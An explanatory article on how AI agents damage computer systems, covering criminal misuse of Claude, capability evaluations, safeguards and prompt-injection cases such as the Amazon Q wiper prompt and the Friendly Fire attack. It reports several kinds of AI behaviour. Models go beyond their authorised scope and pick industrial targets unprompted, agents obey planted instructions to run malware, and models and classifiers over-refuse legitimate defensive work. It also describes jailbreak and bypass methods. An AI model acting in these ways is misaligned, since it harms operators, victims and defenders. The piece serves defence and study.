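# How prompts can drive AI agents to damage critical computer systems, and what limits the harm

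## How an AI agent turns a prompt into actions on a computer system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a computer system and respond to the results. A language model only produces text on its own, but it can install software, change settings or delete a database when connected to a tool that runs programs on a server or sends commands to a cloud provider. Companies use agents to write code, maintain servers and look for security flaws, and the access this work requires also lets the agents do damage. Everything an agent does starts from a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user's request. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent.

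### The agent loop

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: perception, which takes in text and other data; the language model, which reasons and plans; memory; and action, meaning the tools. An ordinary computer program, often called the harness, connects these parts and runs the tools.

For example, an agent looks after the server of a small online shop. The disk is nearly full, so an employee types a request to free some space.

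1. The harness assembles a single text from the system prompt (say, an instruction to maintain the server and keep the shop online), a description of each available tool, and the employee's request.
2. The model processes this text and outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and the settings to use. A sensible first call measures how much space each folder takes up.
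3. The harness checks whether its rules permit the call and, if they do, runs it.
4. The result comes back as text, and the harness adds it to the end of what is already there. It lists 40 gigabytes of old logs and 60 gigabytes in a folder named "backup-old".
5. The model processes the whole text again, now a little longer, and outputs the next call, perhaps to compress all logs older than a month.
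6. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

The model chooses those steps while working toward the employee's goal, so whether it deletes "backup-old" may depend on how it interprets the folder's name. A conventional clean-up script, by contrast, deletes the same folders every night, and an administrator can read it to find out which ones.

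Long tasks make this harder to get right. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being correct, a 100-step task would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Steps in an agent loop are not independent, because an early error stays in the text and feeds into every later decision, as *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the model wrongly notes at step three that "backup-old" is a duplicate, it may well still rely on that at step thirty. However, the result of an action sometimes exposes a mistake in time to correct it.

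The check in step 3 can catch a bad action, but it covers only one call at a time. Zhang and colleagues point out that actions which seem harmless individually can add up to serious damage. For example, the shop's agent might switch off the nightly backup because the disk has no room for it, and an hour later delete yesterday's copy because no active backup job uses it. A reviewer could defend either step, but together they leave the shop with no backup.

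### Where an agent's authority comes from

The harness runs each tool call under an account, and the server or cloud service checks what that account is allowed to do. To show that it may use the account, the harness presents a credential, such as a password, key or token. If the shop's agent runs under an account that can read logs but not delete them, a call to delete them fails however the employee phrased the request. If the agent runs under an administrator's account, nearly any call succeeds.

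Xu and colleagues describe the agent as a deputy that acts with its user's privileges. They connect this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which someone gets a program to misuse its legitimate authority. The risk grows when the agent has broad or long-lasting permissions. Such permissions violate the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs.

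An agent's *scope* is the set of systems and actions that its operator has authorised for a task. Its *reach* is everything it could change or damage with the access it has, regardless of the task. For the shop, the scope might be temporary files and old logs on one machine, but the reach is probably much wider. A web server usually stores the password for the customer database in a configuration file, and an agent that can read that file can get into the database. An administrator can work out an agent's reach with some effort. Scope is harder to determine, because much of it is what the employee meant but did not write down.

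Developers have begun to test whether models stay within their authorised scope. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a security research model released that November, with the explicit aim of keeping it within the researchers' scope. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, which the company modelled on a failure it already knew about. A model that exceeds its scope less often can also still reach the same systems when it does.

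### One stream of text

By step 5 the model is processing a single sequence of text that contains the operator's rules, the employee's request, the names of files and perhaps the contents of some of them. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but this learned tendency can fail. Language models lack the stricter separation available in databases, where a programmer can send a command and a customer's name through separate channels so that the database never runs the name as a command.

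The harness combines material from many sources into one text, and the model cannot reliably identify where a sentence came from or what authority it carries. A line in a log file that reads like an order may therefore have the effect of one. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". They conclude that designers should expect some of this confusion to remain and build systems that can withstand it. If an agent saves notes for later sessions, a planted sentence can also return weeks later as part of the agent's own trusted record.

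### Three routes from a prompt to damage

All three can happen on the shop's server. In one, the user is malicious. A disgruntled employee might tell the agent to wipe the customer database, or an outsider might set up their own agent to break into the server. In another, the employee's request is innocent, but while carrying it out the agent reads instructions that someone has planted in a log entry or a downloaded file, and follows them as if the employee had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The person who planted the instructions may never have had an account on the server. In the third, nobody intends harm. The employee asks for more disk space without mentioning backups, and the agent deletes the only copy of last year's orders.

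The routes matter because they get past different defences. A misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous, may catch a user's request for an attack. It is much less likely to catch the danger in a request to tidy up a disk. Screening the employee's request doesn't help against planted instructions, because the harmful text enters several steps later. Restricting what the agent can reach gives some protection on every route. If its account cannot delete the database, the agent cannot delete it, whether the cause is a saboteur, a planted instruction or a mistake.

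### Runaway behaviour and critical environments

*Runaway behaviour* is harmful action by an agent that goes beyond what its operator authorised and continues or spreads until something stops it. If the shop's agent deletes "backup-old" in one call, reports what it did and stops, that is a single destructive act, not runaway behaviour. The loss may be disastrous for the shop, but the agent has already stopped, so the remaining task is recovery.

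Suppose instead that the server refuses the deletion, and the agent finds another account with more rights and uses it to continue deleting. This is persistent action outside scope, and somebody has to end the process or revoke the credentials to stop it. If the agent also finds a key to a second server and starts work there, the behaviour has spread to other systems, and shutting down the original process may no longer be enough. Xu and colleagues note that injected text can also spread by copying itself across agents that exchange messages, and that a group of agents can produce harm that none of them would have produced alone.

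Under this definition, an agent that carries out a break-in exactly as its criminal operator ordered is not a runaway agent, though the victim is no better off. The distinction matters to anyone trying to stop an agent, because the operator of a runaway agent will usually want to help.

The severity of the harm depends on what relies on the system. A digital environment is *critical* when people's lives, safety or livelihoods depend on a service it keeps running. In electricity and water supply, that includes operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers and pumps. Restoring a file on these computers does not reverse the physical effects of what the equipment has already done. Hospitals depend on patient records, laboratory results and networked bedside devices, and finance depends on the systems that move payments between banks. Cloud hosting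 is also critical because one provider runs servers for thousands of other organisations, including hospitals and banks, so a failure there can reach all of them at once. The shop's server is not critical, but the same agent with the same request would be working in a critical environment if the server stored a hospital's test results, and the prompt might contain nothing to indicate the difference.

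### What current models can do in an attack

An agent needs very little skill to delete a folder, but breaking into a well-run network takes a great deal, which models lacked until recently. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the limit tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

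In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit that takes advantage of it. The improvement was clear in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must break into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also completed the institute's industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it at all.

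Mythos Preview's gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

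Newer models have since done much better than those results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's most realistic test, FrontierCyber, sets objectives against current software and hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra met 86 of the 226 objectives, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34. Another test, CyScenarioBench, covers attacks with many stages.

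| Irregular's tests, success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels by prediction, and the predictions were evidently inaccurate, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The multi-stage result is more informative about agents. Epoch AI had listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 36.7% on the same benchmark in June.

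The newest measurement is the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from 1 December. Its test range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose design had passed a security review, and the builders did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team may matter a good deal, because evasion is the one skill in Irregular's table that barely changed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless wants organisations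 to reassess their resilience now.

OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework; Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the decision on the newer one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra received the rating because, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and new ways to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These findings are compatible, since many real systems are well protected but not fully hardened, and others are less protected still.

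The institute ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Safeguards are separate from a model's ability, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement depends on the developer keeping control of the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's screening. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, trailed the leading closed models by four months on short tasks and seven on long ones, a narrower gap than it had measured before. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, came out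 in September. If the seven-month lag holds, which is far from certain, an open-weight model with similar ability would arrive around April 2027.

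## When the user deliberately asks for damage

In April 2023 someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It ran on Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT models in a loop with web search and a few other tools. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent researched nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other agents and posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. Futurism reported that one of those agents refused to help, saying it stood for peace, although ChaosGPT tried to trick it.

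ChaosGPT achieved nothing, mainly because its model could not turn a grand aim into workable steps and its tools let it do little more than search the web and post tweets. Both obstacles have since shrunk. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network without human help, and anyone can download a harness that comes with attack tools. People who misuse agents also now have more practical goals, such as stealing a customer database or collecting a ransom, which an agent can achieve.

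### Criminal and state-linked use of Claude

In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for extortion. BrainAI Pro's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025) reports that the criminal targeted 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare and emergency services, with ransom demands of more than $500,000. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand and produced the ransom notes that appeared on victims' machines, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

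That November, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. AI CERTs repeats that figure but adds that some researchers urged caution because outsiders had validated little of the account.

Ten months later, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ShinyHunters, in the table, is a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it.

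| Operators | Targets | Work done by agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia-linked espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments, diplomats and drone makers in Ukraine and Europe | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it; a person made each targeting decision | Mail from at least 8 organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
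| Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including government agencies, energy and healthcare | Searched for software flaws and collected documents while the operators were away | Student and citizen records; access to a retailer's live systems |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Did nearly all the work in one theft through a software provider | Data from about 200 of that provider's customers; over a terabyte from another company |
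| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe | Scouted targets and reviewed code | Access to at least 14 targets; about 140,000 records from one platform, including political opinions |

The agents mostly changed how fast attacks move and how much labour they need. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. The attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. People still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Greater autonomy did not reliably bring greater harm, since Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

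Nearly all of this was theft rather than destruction. But an account that lets an intruder copy a database often lets them delete it too, and two details in the report come closer to damage. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in. At the energy company, the intruders claimed they could remotely control the charging current of customers' home car chargers. Anthropic does not say whether they could. It also chose these cases as its most notable, so they are a poor guide to how common such operations are.

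### Attempts on industrial equipment

A January 2026 intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, came closer to physical machinery. The attackers were targeting a series of Mexican government organisations with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude did most of the technical work. Claw Times reported that it also identified the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. The attempt to enter those systems failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* covers the security company Dragos's assessment of the threat to the industrial controls, which found no breach of a control system.

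The security company Forescout tested the next step, taking over the controller itself, and published the results on 1 September 2026. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a conveyor. Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on one model and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar one on their test bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the device but did not gain control of it. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded after they steered it away from dead ends and explained parts of the device's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74.

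The researchers next asked Claude to turn this brief control into lasting access. One of its attempts permanently disabled the controller. In a working plant, whatever the controller ran would probably have stopped until someone installed a new one.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher, working alone, might have done the job faster, more cheaply and without destroying the device. The test also covered only one known flaw on one target. But Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Mythos Preview has since completed an industrial test range that no earlier model had completed. The amount of human help in Forescout's test is therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would need.

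Attackers do not need this level of skill to disrupt a water supply. A few weeks before Forescout published, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the hackers changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Its report does not mention any use of AI. Some utilities briefly suspended water service, and others had sewage floods.

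### The model's trained refusal

Most of the criminals and spies in these cases used a commercial AI service, where a harmful request has to get past several safeguards. One is that developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, so a current model will almost certainly refuse a stranger who plainly asks it to break into the online shop's server and wipe the database.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) indicates how strong this training can be. OpenAI collected requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary form. With the separate screening systems switched off, as they are for vetted users, it still completed only 2.0%, so trained refusal alone stopped nearly all of these requests.

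The weakness is that the model receives only text, so it cannot verify who is typing or who owns the target, and users can lie about both. The operators of the November 2025 campaign got past Claude's refusals by disguising the purpose of their work. In a propaganda operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, Claude objected to scoring employees on their political loyalty, so the user renamed the criteria in neutral terms and continued. An agent also receives a long task as many small steps, and copying a file or creating an account is not suspicious in itself.

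Defenders often need the same thing an attacker needs. A company that has just fixed a known flaw may want to attack its own server to check that the fix works. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write such a test and instead offered a tool for checking software versions. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

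### Misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is separate from the main model, so the developer can replace it without retraining that model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strictest classifiers it had ever used, because the underlying model is as capable at hacking as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Penetration testing, in the second row, means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

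| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, wiping data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, security tests of industrial or payment systems | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
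| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, running servers | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Classifiers make mistakes, and users can sometimes trick them with an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore deliberately sets the threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly will then usually unlock something harmless. A universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, would defeat this precaution. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers searched for one for more than 1,000 hours and found none. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can be made fully resistant.

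A narrower bypass led the US government to impose export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, within days of the launch. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

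Some of the errors have involved obviously harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, presumably because of the biology filter. Bansal gives an overall fallback rate below 5%, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells security professionals to expect high rates, including with the current Fable 5.2.

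When classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable, it normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards but may still answer. The classifiers mainly keep users away from Mythos-level ability, so they may do little to stop someone who needs less. Every cyber operation in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is a good sign for the stricter safeguards, but Fable had been generally available for only about two months when the reporting period ended.

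Insiders pose a different problem because their destructive requests can look like routine work. Suppose the shop's disgruntled employee asks the maintenance agent, which already has an administrator's account, to remove an old customer database. Wiping data is on Anthropic's prohibited list, but running servers is on its benign list, and the request looks like part of running a server. A classifier would need information showing that the database is still in use.

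### Account monitoring and bans

Some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations. An investigator can learn little from a single request to test a password, but the same account testing thousands of passwords for dozens of companies is much stronger evidence of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that follows up leads from detection tools and outside partners, tries to identify the people responsible, bans their accounts and uses the findings to improve the other safeguards.

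Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned more accounts than this, but the study included only those with enough detail for a thorough analysis, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts studied had used AI to build attack tools such as malware.

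A ban often comes after the harm. By the time Anthropic stopped the French-speaking hacktivist, at least 14 organisations had lost control of some of their systems. Attackers may also use other people's accounts. For a month, the hacktivist worked entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. These keys are credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the developer, this traffic appears to come from the legitimate customer, who also pays for it. Revoking the key stops the attacker, but it may also cut off whatever the customer had built on it, possibly including their own security tools.

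### Restricted access to the strongest models

The safeguards described so far try to recognise harmful use by people who already have the model. Developers can also restrict who gets it. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so in April 2026 it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 organisations were getting it then, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Mythos 5 followed in June, again for a small number of Glasswing partners.

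To reach more defenders, OpenAI built a programme, now called Daybreak, that gives people more access as it verifies more about them. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research and that refuse far less. On one set of attack requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% even with Daybreak Blue, so a penetration tester with only that access would still have been refused almost every time. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the same requests, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

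In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group within Daybreak Red. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limited release to fears that malicious users could greatly strengthen cyberattacks with the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported the flaws, which is the main argument for giving defenders such a model.

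Vetting establishes who users are and what they have promised to do, but an approved user can still turn malicious or have their account stolen. OpenAI therefore monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September, it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts. In May, it said it still blocked malicious activity, such as credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems, even for vetted users. It also acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards brings risks from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from misuse, and advises customers to run such agents in a sandbox with a defined scope.

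A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but the group stole API keys from an AI vendor in the process. It then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. A partner company that tests or resells models can evidently be an easier target than the developer.

Restricting access hurts defenders partly because some find it harder to get approved. A bank with a security department can complete an application more easily than a small-town water utility. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others, which helps with the price but not with a shortage of staff. Approved users can also lose access through decisions they do not control. The June export order cut Glasswing partners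 off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and when access resumed, it was at first limited to a set of American organisations.

### Open-weight models

Developers cannot enforce this vetting, monitoring or screening once they have published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do or ban their accounts. The published model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the right skills can remove that refusal with further training. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer cannot recall the copies.

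When Anthropic investigated the Amazon bypass, it gave the same tasks to Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi found the same flaws as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic cited this to show that the bypass had revealed little. The result also means that anyone can get this much help from a model that no developer is monitoring. The tasks were fairly easy, however, so the result does not show that Kimi is as capable as Mythos 5.

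Closed models still lead on harder work, by roughly four to seven months when the AI Security Institute measured the gap in the summer. If that gap has held, today's open-weight models are about as capable as the closed models of last spring and summer, when several of the attackers Anthropic documented were active. Even so, those attackers stole keys for Claude. They may have wanted a better model, or just one that someone else paid for, since large open-weight models need expensive hardware.

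Copying may also shrink the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, of trying to reproduce its models' abilities. A model trained on Claude's answers could gain some of Claude's skill without its classifiers.

Open weights also help defenders. A penetration tester whose requests commercial services keep refusing can run an open-weight model privately, without sending a client's confidential data to anyone. The attacks in Anthropic's report relied on stolen credentials, exposed services and old flaws, so an organisation that deals with those is better protected whichever model the attacker uses.

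### Directed attacks and agents without direction

In a directed attack, a person chooses the victims, or at least sets up the search that finds them. The agent may do nearly all the work after that. ChaosGPT's user instead gave the agent a general aim and left it to decide whom to harm and how.

Some recent operations lie between the two. The Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule without supervising each run. Another of its systems used the results of one scan to choose where to scan next. In Monterrey, Claude chose which industrial systems to target within the utility that people had selected. An agent that widens its own list of targets could reach a critical service that its operator never considered.

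Anthropic's September 2026 report contains no confirmed case of an undirected agent disrupting a critical service. In 2025 someone hid an instruction in Amazon's Q coding assistant telling it to wipe users' systems, and in 2026 agents broke into real organisations during security tests, but in neither case had anyone told the agents to cause harm of their own choosing. Anthropic's evidence also covers only its own models, so it would probably miss an agent like ChaosGPT built on an open-weight model.

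Lack of skill no longer explains the absence of such attacks, at least where the targets are poorly defended. Motive may explain more of it. Criminals want money and spies want particular documents, so both have good reason to keep choosing the targets themselves. An agent that attacks whatever it finds would run up computing bills and attract the police without necessarily earning anything. Those concerns wouldn't deter someone who simply wants destruction, as ChaosGPT's user at least pretended to. Such a person would also not want to help stop the agent, so defenders would have to find and cut off its accounts and servers.

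## When harmful instructions are hidden in what the agent reads

An agent can also damage the systems of a user who asked for nothing harmful. In prompt injection, the harmful instructions come from material the agent reads, and the user is normally the victim, so vetting users does little to prevent it.

### From planted text to damage

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent as a series of stages. The attacker inserts text somewhere, the agent comes across it, the model treats it as an instruction, and the agent acts on it. The effects may then persist or spread until someone detects and repairs them.

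Suppose an attacker posts a product review containing an instruction to delete the online shop's backups. Nothing happens until, weeks later, an employee asks the maintenance agent why the reviews page is slow. The agent opens the reviews, and if the model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task, it outputs a call to delete the backups. The call succeeds if the agent's account has permission to delete them.

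A coding agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a project's notes on how to install the software or run its tests, so developers cannot solve the problem by training models to ignore them all. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and a competent attacker writes instructions that appear to serve it.

The user may not notice that anything went wrong. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an assistant that checks a user's email for urgent messages. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which looks ordinary to the user. Most agents keep records of their tool calls, but these are often too long for anyone to check properly.

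An attacker who has compromised an agent can also extend the attack. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal later. An email assistant might also forward the planted text to all the user's contacts, whose assistants then read it.

### The Amazon Q case

In July 2025 a hacker got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The prompt was in the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), but that figure counts all installs, not just those of the altered version.

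Anyone may propose a change to the extension's public source code. The hacker told the news outlet 404 Media that they submitted a proposal on 13 July and were then handed administrator credentials "on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a token in the system that builds the extension, which had broader access than it should have. The hacker used the token to add code to the project, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

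The added prompt directed Amazon Q to wipe the user's files and cloud resources and to keep going until it finished. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* lists stored data, running servers and user accounts among the cloud targets. Developers' computers often hold credentials for their employers' cloud accounts, so a working version could have destroyed far more than the files on a laptop.

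AWS's controls did not stop the malicious code from reaching customers, but the company found that a syntax error had kept it from running and said that no customer resources were affected. The hacker claimed to have broken the prompt on purpose, to warn about Amazon's security and test whether the company would admit the failure.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It did not publish a bulletin for customers until the evening of 23 July, six days after releasing 1.84.0 and several hours after 404 Media had published the story. At first AWS mentioned only an attempted "potentially unapproved code modification". In an update on 25 July, it confirmed that malicious code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove any remaining copies. McLaughlin criticised the delay in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security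 Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

This injection was unusual because the text was part of the extension itself. AWS said the code targeted the commands that Amazon Q runs, so the model would probably have received the prompt as if the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust web pages and files would not have helped, but reviewing the code before release or giving the token narrower permissions might have.

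### Security agents that ran malware

Other attackers have put destructive text in material that agents read during normal work. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not, according to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*.

In July, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a subtler attack called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program, along with documentation that made running it look like a routine part of checking the library's security. When they asked coding agents to test the library's security, the agents ran the program without asking for approval.

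The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote the planted text for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the others. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in some runs the newer models identified a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code but ran the program anyway. The article does not report how often the attack succeeded.

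Both agents ran in optional modes in which a classifier approves commands it considers safe and a person sees only the rest. The setup also had no sandbox between the agent and the computer. The demonstration ended once the program had run, and nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. But a real attacker's program could have used whatever the agent's account could reach, including keys stored on the machine.

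The institute argues that no model update can stop models from confusing the code they read with instructions, and it questions whether agents can ever be fit for safety-critical systems. One attack carried over easily to four models, which suggests that the weakness is widespread. However, all four models came out before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the newer generation has resisted injection much better in other tests, so the institute's claim about every future model goes beyond its evidence. Its practical advice against giving untrusted code to an agent that can run commands and reach the user's credentials is easier to defend, but it is awkward for the many security teams that bought these agents to inspect such code.

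### Instruction files that agents trust

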